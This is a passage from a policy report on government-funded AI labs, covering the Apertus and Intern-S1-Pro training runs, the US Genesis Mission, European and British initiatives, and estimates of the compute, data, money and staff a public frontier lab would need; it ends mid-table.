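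The team trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team's estimate is 7% higher. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and other lost time. The team thinks it could now repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Nearly a third of those hours would still go to something other than training.

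The engineers learned a lot from what went wrong. Early runs on 2,048 chips kept slowing down unpredictably, and the engineers traced this to slow storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver software. A bug in the Linux operating system crashed whole machines until they installed a patch. They also had to choose how often to save the model. Frequent saves waste time, but rare ones mean losing more work at each failure. They used a standard formula:

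best interval between saves ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a training run's progress takes 10 seconds and something fails every five hours, the best interval between saves is ten minutes. On Alps, a public supercomputer, failures came every few hours. Meta's Llama 3 run failed about as often with four times as many chips, which suggests that training can be less reliable on a public supercomputer than on a company's cluster. By the end, the team's runs on Alps were steady and kept 80% of the ideal speed on 4,096 chips.

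Apertus also produced findings that testers could not easily have obtained from a finished model. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which matters for copyright and privacy. To prevent this, the team left some tokens out of the error calculation during training, so that the model was never trained to predict a complete passage. To test the method, they planted extracts from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and later prompted the model with the opening of each extract. It reproduced these extracts no better than ones that were not in its training data.

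The method failed in 22 of 10,672 trials, when the model recited long stretches of famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The training software chose which tokens to skip based on the 50 tokens before them. Famous texts appear all over the web with different line breaks, so the software skipped different tokens in different copies, and the model could learn the whole passage by combining the copies. An outside tester could have found that the model recites Shakespeare, but would have struggled to explain why without knowing how often each text appeared in the training data and in what form.

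A second experiment is directly relevant to regulation. The team excluded websites whose owners had told AI crawlers to keep out by January 2025, even from copies of the web made earlier. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan and colleagues, 2025), by members of the team, compared small models trained with and without such sites. It found that excluding them caused almost no loss of general knowledge, but some loss in specialised fields such as medicine when major publishers were missing. A government weighing an opt-out rule would want this kind of evidence, and the models in the experiment had only 1.5 billion parameters. This supports the case for a public lab that trains small models, but does little to justify training at the frontier.

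Apertus has had a mixed reception as a product. According to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, people have downloaded it more than four million times, and the canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate official documents, some of them sensitive. But in the team's own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses and likes Apertus, estimates that it launched about two years behind the best American models. Liip, an agency in Zurich, has not yet used it for a client.

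Some of the gap comes from the data rules. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that full openness affects performance because it rules out some data. The experiment with small models suggests that opt-outs alone reduce performance only slightly, so other causes are probably more important. One is post-training, because the first release did not use reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which leading developers had been using for a year. The team listed it as future work.

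Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that the team trained the larger model on 2 trillion more tokens, including images and audio, and added an optional reasoning mode. The extra training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in CSCS's announcement (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". He wants trustworthy AI that others can build on, and the project has done fairly well by that measure.

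Unlike BigScience, it has also kept a team together. EPFL's *Apertus* describes a development team of specialised engineers and researchers who will keep updating the model. According to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, they are now training Apertus 2.0 on thousands of chips and plan to release it in early 2027, and Schlag calls it the largest model they can train on their own infrastructure. He justified the effort by saying that access to international AI is not guaranteed. American export controls had cut off Anthropic's models only a few months earlier. The team also lacks the feedback from everyday users that companies have in abundance. Since September, the Swiss company Proton has let people who use Apertus in its chat assistant share their conversations with the researchers.

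### Shanghai AI Laboratory

On 4 February 2026, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government backs, released Intern-S1-Pro, a much larger model with a trillion parameters. It contains 512 small networks called experts but uses only eight of them, or about 22 billion parameters, at a time, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The laboratory built it for science, particularly chemistry, materials, biology and earth science.

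The laboratory did not train this model from nothing. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) explains that the team copied the experts of an earlier model, Intern-S1, to make a larger set and then continued training on 6 trillion tokens. Intern-S1 was itself built on Qwen3, a model from the company Alibaba. The rule of thumb gives an idea of how much of the work each did:

- Alibaba's Qwen3: 6 × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
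- Intern-S1: 6 × (2.8 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- Intern-S1-Pro: 6 × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP

About three quarters of the pre-training compute behind China's largest public model therefore came from a company. The newer *Intern-S2-Preview*, with 35 billion parameters, also starts from an Alibaba model. The laboratory pre-trained its InternLM2 models from scratch in 2024, but it has evidently decided that repeating Alibaba's work is a poor use of its chips.

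Building on someone else's model still requires skill. In one experiment on a smaller model, the team compared two ways of distributing the copied experts among groups. After 2,000 training steps, one version was slightly better than the original model and the other had lost more than 20 points. The team also reports that quadrupling the size of Intern-S1 reduced training efficiency by only about 20%. The laboratory's staff are gaining experience with very large models, including reinforcement learning at a trillion parameters, and the laboratory publishes its training software for others to use.

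The team says its model is among the best open models in general ability and beats private models on specialised scientific tasks. The team chose many of those tasks and trained the model for them, so the second claim needs independent testing. Even if that claim is right, the laboratory has shown only that a public body can lead in a field it cares about by starting from a company's open weights.

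### How the models compare

The table compares each model's training run with the largest publicly estimated run of its time. The figures for Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Main public funder | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest known run at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | France | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | Abu Dhabi | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
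| Apertus 70B (2025) | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | Shanghai | 1 trillion, 22 billion used per token | 6 trillion, after earlier training | 7.9 × 10²³, after earlier training | Grok 4 or larger |

BLOOM and Falcon each used about a sixth of the compute of the largest training run at the time. Apertus used about 1% of the compute of Grok 4, the largest run when it was trained. That comparison is harsh because xAI got so little performance for its compute, but Apertus also used only a tenth of the compute estimated for GPT-5. Public labs have trained larger models over time, but companies have increased their spending much faster.

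### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the largest public AI programme in the United States, mostly leaves general-purpose models to companies. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and the Department of Energy runs it through its 17 national laboratories and their supercomputers. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year, including 12 larger awards worth a total of $159 million. One team will simulate a fusion device, and another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold to train biological models.

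Companies supply most of the general-purpose AI. Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes open-weight models, is to be the model provider at the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the 24 organisations with collaboration agreements.

The programme does plan a model of its own, Genesis-Science-1, but a start-up, Arcee AI, will train it. According to Arcee's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will find the computing power, choose the training data, and carry out both pre-training and post-training. Government scientists will provide data, design realistic research tasks and check the results. The government owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has spoken of a gap in its AI computing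 capacity (Liu, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, 2026), which may explain why it is relying on a start-up to find chips.

The scientists will still learn something from this. Their tasks will reproduce real working conditions, such as an old Fortran program or a half-finished simulation with conflicting logs, and Arcee will use some of them for reinforcement learning. Every private frontier lab values the ability to design tasks a model can learn from and scoring rules it can't exploit. The scientists should also become good testers of AI in their own fields. But Arcee's engineers will gain most of the practical knowledge of training, because they will choose the mix of data, watch the run and decide what to do when it becomes unstable. Putting a few national-laboratory engineers on Arcee's team would be an inexpensive improvement.

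The government will at least own a copy of the model. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that the department's laboratories may need to run a model on their own machines and keep the same version for years. Open weights allow this, and they would also protect the laboratories if a company withdrew its model or fell out with the White House.

Lockwood doubts that governments can keep AI experts. In his notes on the subject, he advises the laboratories to plan for constant turnover, as they do with the temporary research posts attached to new supercomputers, whose holders often move on to industry. The careers of the people who built BLOOM and Falcon support his view. Turnover is less of a problem if a lab trains people faster than it loses them, and former staff who stay in the country may still advise the government or return to it later.

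### Paying with credits

Much of the support for the Genesis Mission comes as computing time, access to models or staff time instead of money. Industry has committed about $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. FedScoop's earlier *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* puts Nvidia's share at $1 billion, AMD's at $500 million and OpenAI's at $200 million. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November allowed about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Lawmakers have not agreed on a final figure, so a temporary measure funds the department at the previous year's level until 11 December.

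What scientists can learn from a contribution depends on its form. Credits for OpenAI's models let them use those models and perhaps test them, but not train them from scratch. Computing time is more flexible. If a tenth of Nvidia's $1 billion came as chip time, at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, it would cover 33 million GPU-hours, enough for five training runs the size of the main Apertus run. The Genesis Mission could therefore probably find the computing power to train a public model of that size. But credits don't pay salaries, and a permanent team of engineers would need money from Congress.

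A company that values donated credits at its normal prices will report more than the gift costs it, and users who build their work around its tools may later become paying customers. These gifts can still be good for science, but a government that regulates these companies and hopes to learn independently how their systems work has a reason not to depend on them.

That dependence is especially awkward for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use frontier systems to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the government has committed £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic will each provide £100 million in credits. Two thirds of the promised support therefore comes from companies whose models may create biological risks. If the lab finds that one of those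 models is dangerous, it will have to say so to a company that supplies a third of its resources. The lab will build expertise in biology and in using AI, which Britain needs, but nobody has asked it to train a frontier system.

### Europe's new attempts

The European Union is again trying to build a frontier model. In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC, which buys and runs Europe's shared supercomputers, launched a competition to train an open-weight model with at least 400 billion parameters. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) says the model should outperform the current state of the art. The single winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing resources for a year. The organisers planned to announce the winner in May 2026, so a winner chosen on schedule would still be partway through its year of access in December.

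The prize looks too small for its ambition. If EuroHPC's machines have about 50,000 AI chips between them, 2.5% is 1,250 chips, or about 11 million GPU-hours in a year. At the speed the Swiss team achieved, that would yield about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though the real figure would be lower because many of the chips are older. The winner would have roughly twice the compute used for Apertus but less than OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Methods have improved since then, which makes the comparison less discouraging, but the leading American and Chinese labs have those methods too.

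The rules also determine who will learn from the work. A private company must lead the project, though universities may join as partners. Applicants must have experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters, which few organisations in Europe have. The public will get the weights and a description of the architecture, but most of the training experience will probably go to a company that already has some. This may be sensible if the aim is a strong European model, but a regulator in Brussels that wants experienced engineers would get more from a scheme that reserved places for its own staff.

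Britain has chosen to look for different methods instead. In June 2026 it announced two university labs that will share up to £60 million over six years, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. University College London leads one, which will develop open-source AI for widely available hardware. Oxford leads the other, which will study how AI can learn more efficiently. Jakob Foerster, who heads the Oxford lab, said Britain could not win by trying to outspend the largest companies. The funding averages up to £5 million a year for each lab, plus computing time worth tens of millions of pounds between them, which is far less than those companies spend.

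These labs are more likely to produce researchers than models that rival GPT-6. Each has £2 million to hire at least ten doctoral students, and since a doctorate usually takes three or four years, the first will probably finish around 2030. Twenty graduates would be a useful addition to a testing institute with about 100 staff, but they will be free to work anywhere, and the announcement mentions no requirement to spend time in government.

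## The computing power, data and money a public frontier lab would need

Jakob Foerster's remark that Britain cannot outspend the largest companies leaves open how much a public lab would need to spend to reach the frontier. That amount keeps changing because the frontier is set by the best current system, so a lab that takes two years to match today's leading model will be about two years behind when it succeeds.

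### Measuring distance from the frontier

The most direct way to measure how far a finished model is behind the frontier is to test its capability. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the leading score on its combined index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a model 14 points below the leader is about a year behind. A government still planning a lab has no model to test, so it has to estimate the gap from the training compute it could afford.

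The distance in compute is a ratio, the largest known training run divided by the lab's own. If the largest run grows by a steady factor each year, the ratio converts into time:

years behind = ln(largest run ÷ the lab's run) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. A lab whose largest training run uses a fifth of the leader's compute is therefore about a year behind, and one using a twenty-fifth is about two years behind.

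That pace may not last. The total computing power of AI chips sold grows only about 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. This has been possible because most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI. The top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on how fast chipmakers can produce chips.

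### First example: Apertus

Apertus 70B, the Swiss public model, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The largest published estimate for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4. The second figure is about 80 times the first, and

ln 80 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 2.7 years

With fourfold growth the answer is 3.2 years, and with sixfold growth it is 2.4 years. The 2.7-year result also fits the historical record. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and 2.7 years earlier was late 2022, between Google's PaLM (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

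The Apertus figure is reliable because the team published the model's size and the number of training tokens. The Grok 4 figure is much less reliable because Epoch AI based it on what is known about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. Even so, an error of a factor of two would change the answer by only about five months.

The choice of comparison matters more. Against the speculative estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Apertus was only about a year and a half behind, and GPT-5 was the better model. Federico Magnolfi judged that Apertus launched about two years behind the best American models, a lag that falls between the two results.

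Nobody has published a compute estimate for the closed models released in 2026, so the largest known training run is now well over a year old. Estimates for closed models were already becoming less certain. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, a range equivalent to more than a year of growth in training compute, and marks its figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

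If fivefold growth has continued since Grok 4, the largest run in December 2026 was around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Apertus is now about four years behind. But growth may have slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 made many people in AI companies more sceptical about ever-larger pre-training runs, but argued that the race to scale them up was not over. Since September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), whether anyone will pass 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Companies keep these numbers private, so someone may already have done so.

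To close an eightyfold compute gap in three years while frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a lab would have to multiply its compute by about 22 every year. If frontier compute grew only as fast as chip sales, the lab would still need about elevenfold growth a year.

### Second example: 100 million GPU-hours a year

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) to set up a non-profit research lab. They are studying whether to give it 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public machines, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* gives that figure as the maximum. The founders have not said which sites would supply the hours.

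A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours is about 11,400 chips running without a break, slightly more than the whole of Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of recent years, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format often used for training. Large runs typically achieve around 40% of a chip's top speed. A year's allocation would then provide

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

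A run the size of Grok 4's would use up the entire allocation for about three and a half years.

The speed of the chips is the least certain input. The Swiss team got about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second from each chip on Alps, and at that speed the run would take nearly five years. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, a total EFAI would reach in two and a half years. The two Grok 4 figures imply about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, which is fast for an H100 but possible if xAI did part of the work in a less precise number format. The newest chips are more than twice as fast as an H100, but some of Europe's public machines have much older ones.

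In practice no lab would spend three years on one training run, because others would start later, with better chips and methods, and finish first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes runs longer than a year as unlikely under current conditions. Libnanews also points out that the value of the hours depends on whether EFAI can bring enough chips together for the most demanding experiments, since hours on seven separate machines are not equivalent to hours on one large cluster. To repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days, a lab would need about 100,000 H100s working together, nine times what EFAI would have on average.

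A smaller run of 20 million GPU-hours, a fifth of one year's allocation, would be more sensible. It would provide about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than was used to train GPT-4 and nearly five times as much as for Apertus. With all 11,400 chips in one place, it would take about ten weeks. EFAI would also have much more computing power than the EU's existing attempt at a large public model. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* reports that in June the Commission awarded a consortium called EUROPA 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. That is about 11 million GPU-hours on the estimate given earlier.

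EFAI's founders want it to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and scientific simulation, and it isn't planning to copy Grok 4.

### What the final run leaves out

Estimates of training compute usually cover only one successful run. In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) notes that a developer also needs computing power for experiments, for post-training, which has become much more expensive since 2025, and for the AI agents that write much of its research code.

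The leading companies' data centres are large enough to train many versions of a model and keep the best. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could train more than 20 GPT-4-scale models a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to train over 225 a month by the end of 2027. At the 2025 rate, a company could have repeated the main Apertus training run in about eleven hours. The Swiss team had one serious attempt at its 70-billion-parameter model, while a company with that data centre could have tried dozens of versions.

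Unlike the cost of training a model, the cost of serving it grows with the number of users. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, that several countries should train a model together and each pay for their own use of it. A lab meant to build expertise in government could avoid most of the cost of serving users by limiting access to a few departments, although it would then learn less from users.

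A single run is therefore a poor guide to a lab's total needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) may be a better one. It estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. The estimates include rented chips, which some of these companies depend on heavily.

### Three estimates of the cost

Many governments could afford one final training run for a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's cost $490 million. Staying near the frontier costs far more, and published estimates of how much differ by more than a factor of ten.

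The most transparent calculation is in *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a European lab with computing power competitive with the leading companies by 2026. It budgets €13 billion for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, each containing two AI chips, at €65,000 a unit. Connections between the chips add about €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power equipment for 470 megawatts add €6.5 billion. The rest of the budget covers 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 each a year, electricity, and €1 billion for other running costs. The total is €31.5 billion over three years, which the paper presents as a range of €30–35 billion.

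Most of Juijn and colleagues' sums are correct. They count €1.5 billion for electricity, but the price and load they state give about €0.9 billion. The difference hardly affects the total. If each chip ran at twice the speed assumed for EFAI's chips, the machine could do about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, which is five times the estimate for Grok 4 and very large by any published figure. Juijn and colleagues add that if the lab failed, it could recover most of the infrastructure cost by renting out the chips. This seems optimistic, because chips lose value as faster ones come out.

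Abecassis and colleagues don't give a budget for the multinational lab they propose, but they use past trends to project the cost of the leading training run and the leading computing cluster. The leading run cost about $480 million in 2025 and would cost $6.6 billion in 2028 if the cost keeps growing 2.4-fold a year. The leading cluster cost $3 billion in 2025 and would cost $20.6 billion in 2028, at 1.9-fold growth a year. The training figure excludes salaries, and a leading company may pay for several runs and several clusters in a year. They warn that the method has significant limitations, and others expect faster growth. Anthropic's chief executive, for instance, once predicted that runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while the trend used here gives $1.15 billion for that year.

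Leicht wanted to price a project that could reach the frontier and stay there even if the United States opposed it. He arrived at roughly $500 billion over four years:

- $275–300 billion for 3 million chips and the data centres to hold them
- $80 billion to keep voters and host regions on side, for example through cheaper electricity
- $65 billion for staff
- $25 billion to rent computing power until the data centres open
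- $25 billion to buy out about half of the AI companies in the participating countries
- $16 billion for energy, power grids and access to foreign AI agents

He writes that he is not an expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. He also doubts that any group of governments would pay.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
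|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Grok 4 | One final run in 2025 | $490 million |
| Abecassis and colleagues | One leading run in 2028 | $6.6 billion |
| Abecassis and colleagues | One leading cluster in 2028 | $20.6 billion |
| Juijn and colleagues | A lab with 400,000 chips for three years | €31.5 billion |
| Leicht | A project with 3 million chips for four years | about $500 billion |

The last two differ mainly because Leicht wants 7.5 times as many chips as Juijn and colleagues do. His cost per chip, including the data centre, is also higher, at $92,000–100,000 compared with their €61,000, partly because he expects an inexperienced builder to pay extra. He based the number of chips on one major American lab's planned expansion, while Juijn and colleagues say Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies at their current methods.

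Neither figure measures what expertise would cost a government. At $3 an hour, EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours would be worth about $300 million a year, enough to train larger models than any Switzerland or France has trained.

### What companies spend

Major American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Spread evenly over its years, Juijn and colleagues' budget would be about 2% of the $600 billion annually, and Leicht's would be about 20%.

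The comparison exaggerates what a public lab would need, because much of that money pays for serving billions of customers, who also bring in revenue. Leicht offers a closer comparison with Anthropic, which pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. Juijn and colleagues' entire three-year budget would cover that contract for a little over two years.

Europe's main public response is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI. The EU and national governments are to provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, reports that only about €1 billion of this is committed. That figure probably reflects the first phase, which offers up to €100 million of EU money to each of four smaller sites and up to €200 million to each of three larger ones (ITPro, *Applications open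 for EU AI gigafactories*).

The four smaller sites are planned to have 25,000–75,000 chips each and the larger ones 40,000–100,000, according to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. At full size the seven sites would have 600,000 chips in total, more than Juijn and colleagues wanted for their lab. But private consortia will run them for start-ups, companies, universities and public bodies, and a public lab would be one customer among many. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Bidding closed last month, and construction is not due to start until later in 2027.

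### Electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Grok 4's training used about 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost around €22 million at the price Juijn and colleagues assume. Getting enough power to one place is harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Colossus drew about 150 megawatts with 100,000 H100s. At that rate, EFAI's 11,400 chips would need about 17 megawatts, which an existing computing centre might be able to supply. Juijn and colleagues' lab would need 470 megawatts for its equipment alone, and Leicht's project would need 5–6 gigawatts, more than most nuclear power stations produce.

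Leicht would spread the demand for electricity across places with spare supply, such as France and Finland for nuclear power and Scandinavia, Spain and Australia for renewables. He points out that Germany built terminals for imported gas within ten months in 2022. But that was an emergency that affected voters' heating bills, and a research lab seems unlikely to create the same urgency. The supply of power would therefore limit a lab that tried to match the leaders, but one that stayed a year or two behind could probably find enough.

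### Chips and export controls

American companies design nearly all the chips suitable for frontier training. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. It hopes steady demand from the sites will encourage European companies to design their own processors, but that could take many years.

A country outside the United States thus depends on Washington's permission to buy chips. After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, Leicht expects the American government to restrict chips in the same way if a foreign lab seems likely to succeed. He proposes that the participating countries threaten to respond by no longer selling America the machines and materials needed to make chips, above all the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. He hopes that Nvidia, which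 needs both the machines and the customers, would then lobby for the project. He admits that this is very risky, because it would use up leverage that Europe might need for something else.

Chips are still safer to depend on than models. A supplier can cut off access to a model in hours, while chips that a government has already bought keep working until they wear out or become obsolete. A lab that rents from an American cloud company loses this advantage, which is why Juijn and colleagues oppose relying on foreign providers. Abecassis and colleagues would accept renting at the start. The lab may have little choice, since they count only about 79,000 H100-equivalents in the known clusters of the G7 countries other than the United States, fewer than it would take to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. The count misses many machines, but its rough size is still discouraging.

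An American public lab would have no export problem, though it would have to compete with the companies for chips. American allies could also join a project led by the United States. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to carry out frontier training runs, with access to chips as an incentive for the allies. The allies would then have less reason to fear being cut off from chips, but they would also be less independent.

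### Lawful training data

The amount of text a lab needs grows with its computing power. If it follows the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, then

training tokens ≈ √(20 × training compute ÷ 6)

For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP this gives about 41 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Apertus and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. A public lab can't take whatever it finds online, but it may not need 41 trillion different tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text. A collection the size of Apertus's, which left out sites that had refused AI crawlers, might therefore be large enough.

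Data quality is a bigger problem than quantity. The Apertus team's experiment suggests that respecting data owners' refusals mainly causes losses in fields such as medicine, where a public lab could buy licences from the major publishers. Abecassis and colleagues note that the most expensive data comes from experts who label and correct examples, which companies pay for privately on a huge scale. They suggest that countries share the cost and pool data that governments and national industries already hold. Health and tax records could be very useful for some purposes, but privacy law limits what a lab may do with them, and a model that memorised them would be a serious liability.

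European copyright law may favour a public lab. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners can't opt out as they can with other users. A non-profit lab could probably use this exception, but its claim to it would weaken if it gave corporate sponsors privileged access to the results. EFAI will have to be careful about this because its founders want both open science and spin-off companies, and have not yet settled the terms for releasing models.

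Ignoring copyright law can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated copies of their books, about three times what Grok 4 cost to train. A government caught pirating books would also find it harder to enforce copyright rules against companies.

### Whether better methods could replace chips

Many supporters of a European lab hope to avoid much of this expense by finding a better method. Juijn and colleagues would divide the lab's computing power among three to ten research programmes that companies neglect, such as systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic, or systems with mathematically provable safety. Abecassis and colleagues also want to bet on new algorithms, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Belfield concedes that his own proposals, which assume that progress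 depends on ever more compute, would be much less compelling after a large improvement in algorithms.

The best evidence for this hope is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which performs about as well as Grok 4 although its training run is estimated to have been slightly smaller than Apertus's. The 2.7-year gap between Apertus and Grok 4 therefore partly reflects how well each team used its chips.

Leicht calls bets on a new approach long shots, arguing that if a much better method exists, a company with more chips and researchers will probably find it first. Universities have sometimes found better methods first, including FlashAttention, but companies soon adopted them and would do the same with a public lab's breakthrough. A method that needed a tenth of the compute would be equivalent to about 1.4 years of growth in frontier compute, but only while nobody else had it. OpenAI kept its reasoning methods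 secret, and its lead over DeepSeek still lasted only a few months. A lab committed to open science would lose its lead even sooner.

A small lab could keep its advantage only if the new method gained little from additional computing power, since rich companies have more chips. Juijn and colleagues think this unlikely because researchers have found steady gains from scale in many kinds of model. They conclude that whichever approach works best will need a great deal of compute to become competitive, and so they see research into new methods as a reason to buy more chips.

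Efficient methods are more promising for a lab that is content to stay behind the leading labs. Leicht objects that such a lab would be useless if Washington kept the best systems to itself, as he fears it might. This objection is strong if the aim is independence from American suppliers, but weak if the aim is expertise. A harder problem is that followers rely on the leaders' model outputs and coding agents, and Leicht reports that Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

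A public lab should therefore plan not to rely on copying. If copying cuts a follower's compute by a factor of three to five, matching Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP) without it would take about 1.7–2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is at most a fifth of the compute EFAI might receive in a year, so the lab would have plenty left for experiments, though it would still need engineers as good as Moonshot's.

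## The people and the legal form a public frontier lab would need

Engineers as good as Moonshot's are scarce, but a public lab would need hundreds of technical staff at most. Papers on large models list the people who worked on them, sometimes by job, which gives a rough idea of the team size needed.

### Who trains a large model

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 credits about 280 people. They worked on pre-training, long documents, images, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment. The pre-training staff expanded the computing cluster, prepared the data, wrote the software that splits the work across chips, and designed the network and the algorithm that adjusts its weights. One group handled "hardware correctness", which includes finding chips that give wrong answers without crashing. Another did "training run babysitting", watching the run and stepping in when it went wrong.

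These specialists can't easily stand in for one another. jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and a mediocre one. jhallard also acknowledges that luck matters a great deal, since engineers choose settings on a hunch and sometimes can't explain why an experiment worked. A public lab should therefore have at least two people in each critical speciality, so that one resignation doesn't stop a run, and enough computing time to try again after at least one failure.

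| Model | Developer | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | Meta | 19 |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | Allen Institute for AI | about 40 |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public institutions | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | about 200 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | about 280 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Meta | more than 500 |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Google | more than 3,000 |

These numbers are not counts of full-time staff. Meta credited anyone who worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project, and DeepSeek's list includes people who labelled data or handled business and compliance. Google's list covers a whole family of models. OPT had only 19 authors, but they could rely on clusters and support staff that Meta already had. A public lab with no products to sell could probably repeat Apertus with about 100 people and attempt something like DeepSeek-V3 with about 200.

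### The wage bill

The cost of employing 200 people depends mostly on whose pay the lab tries to match. The figures below use the salaries given earlier and add a third for benefits.

| Pay per person | Yearly bill for 200 people |
|---|---|
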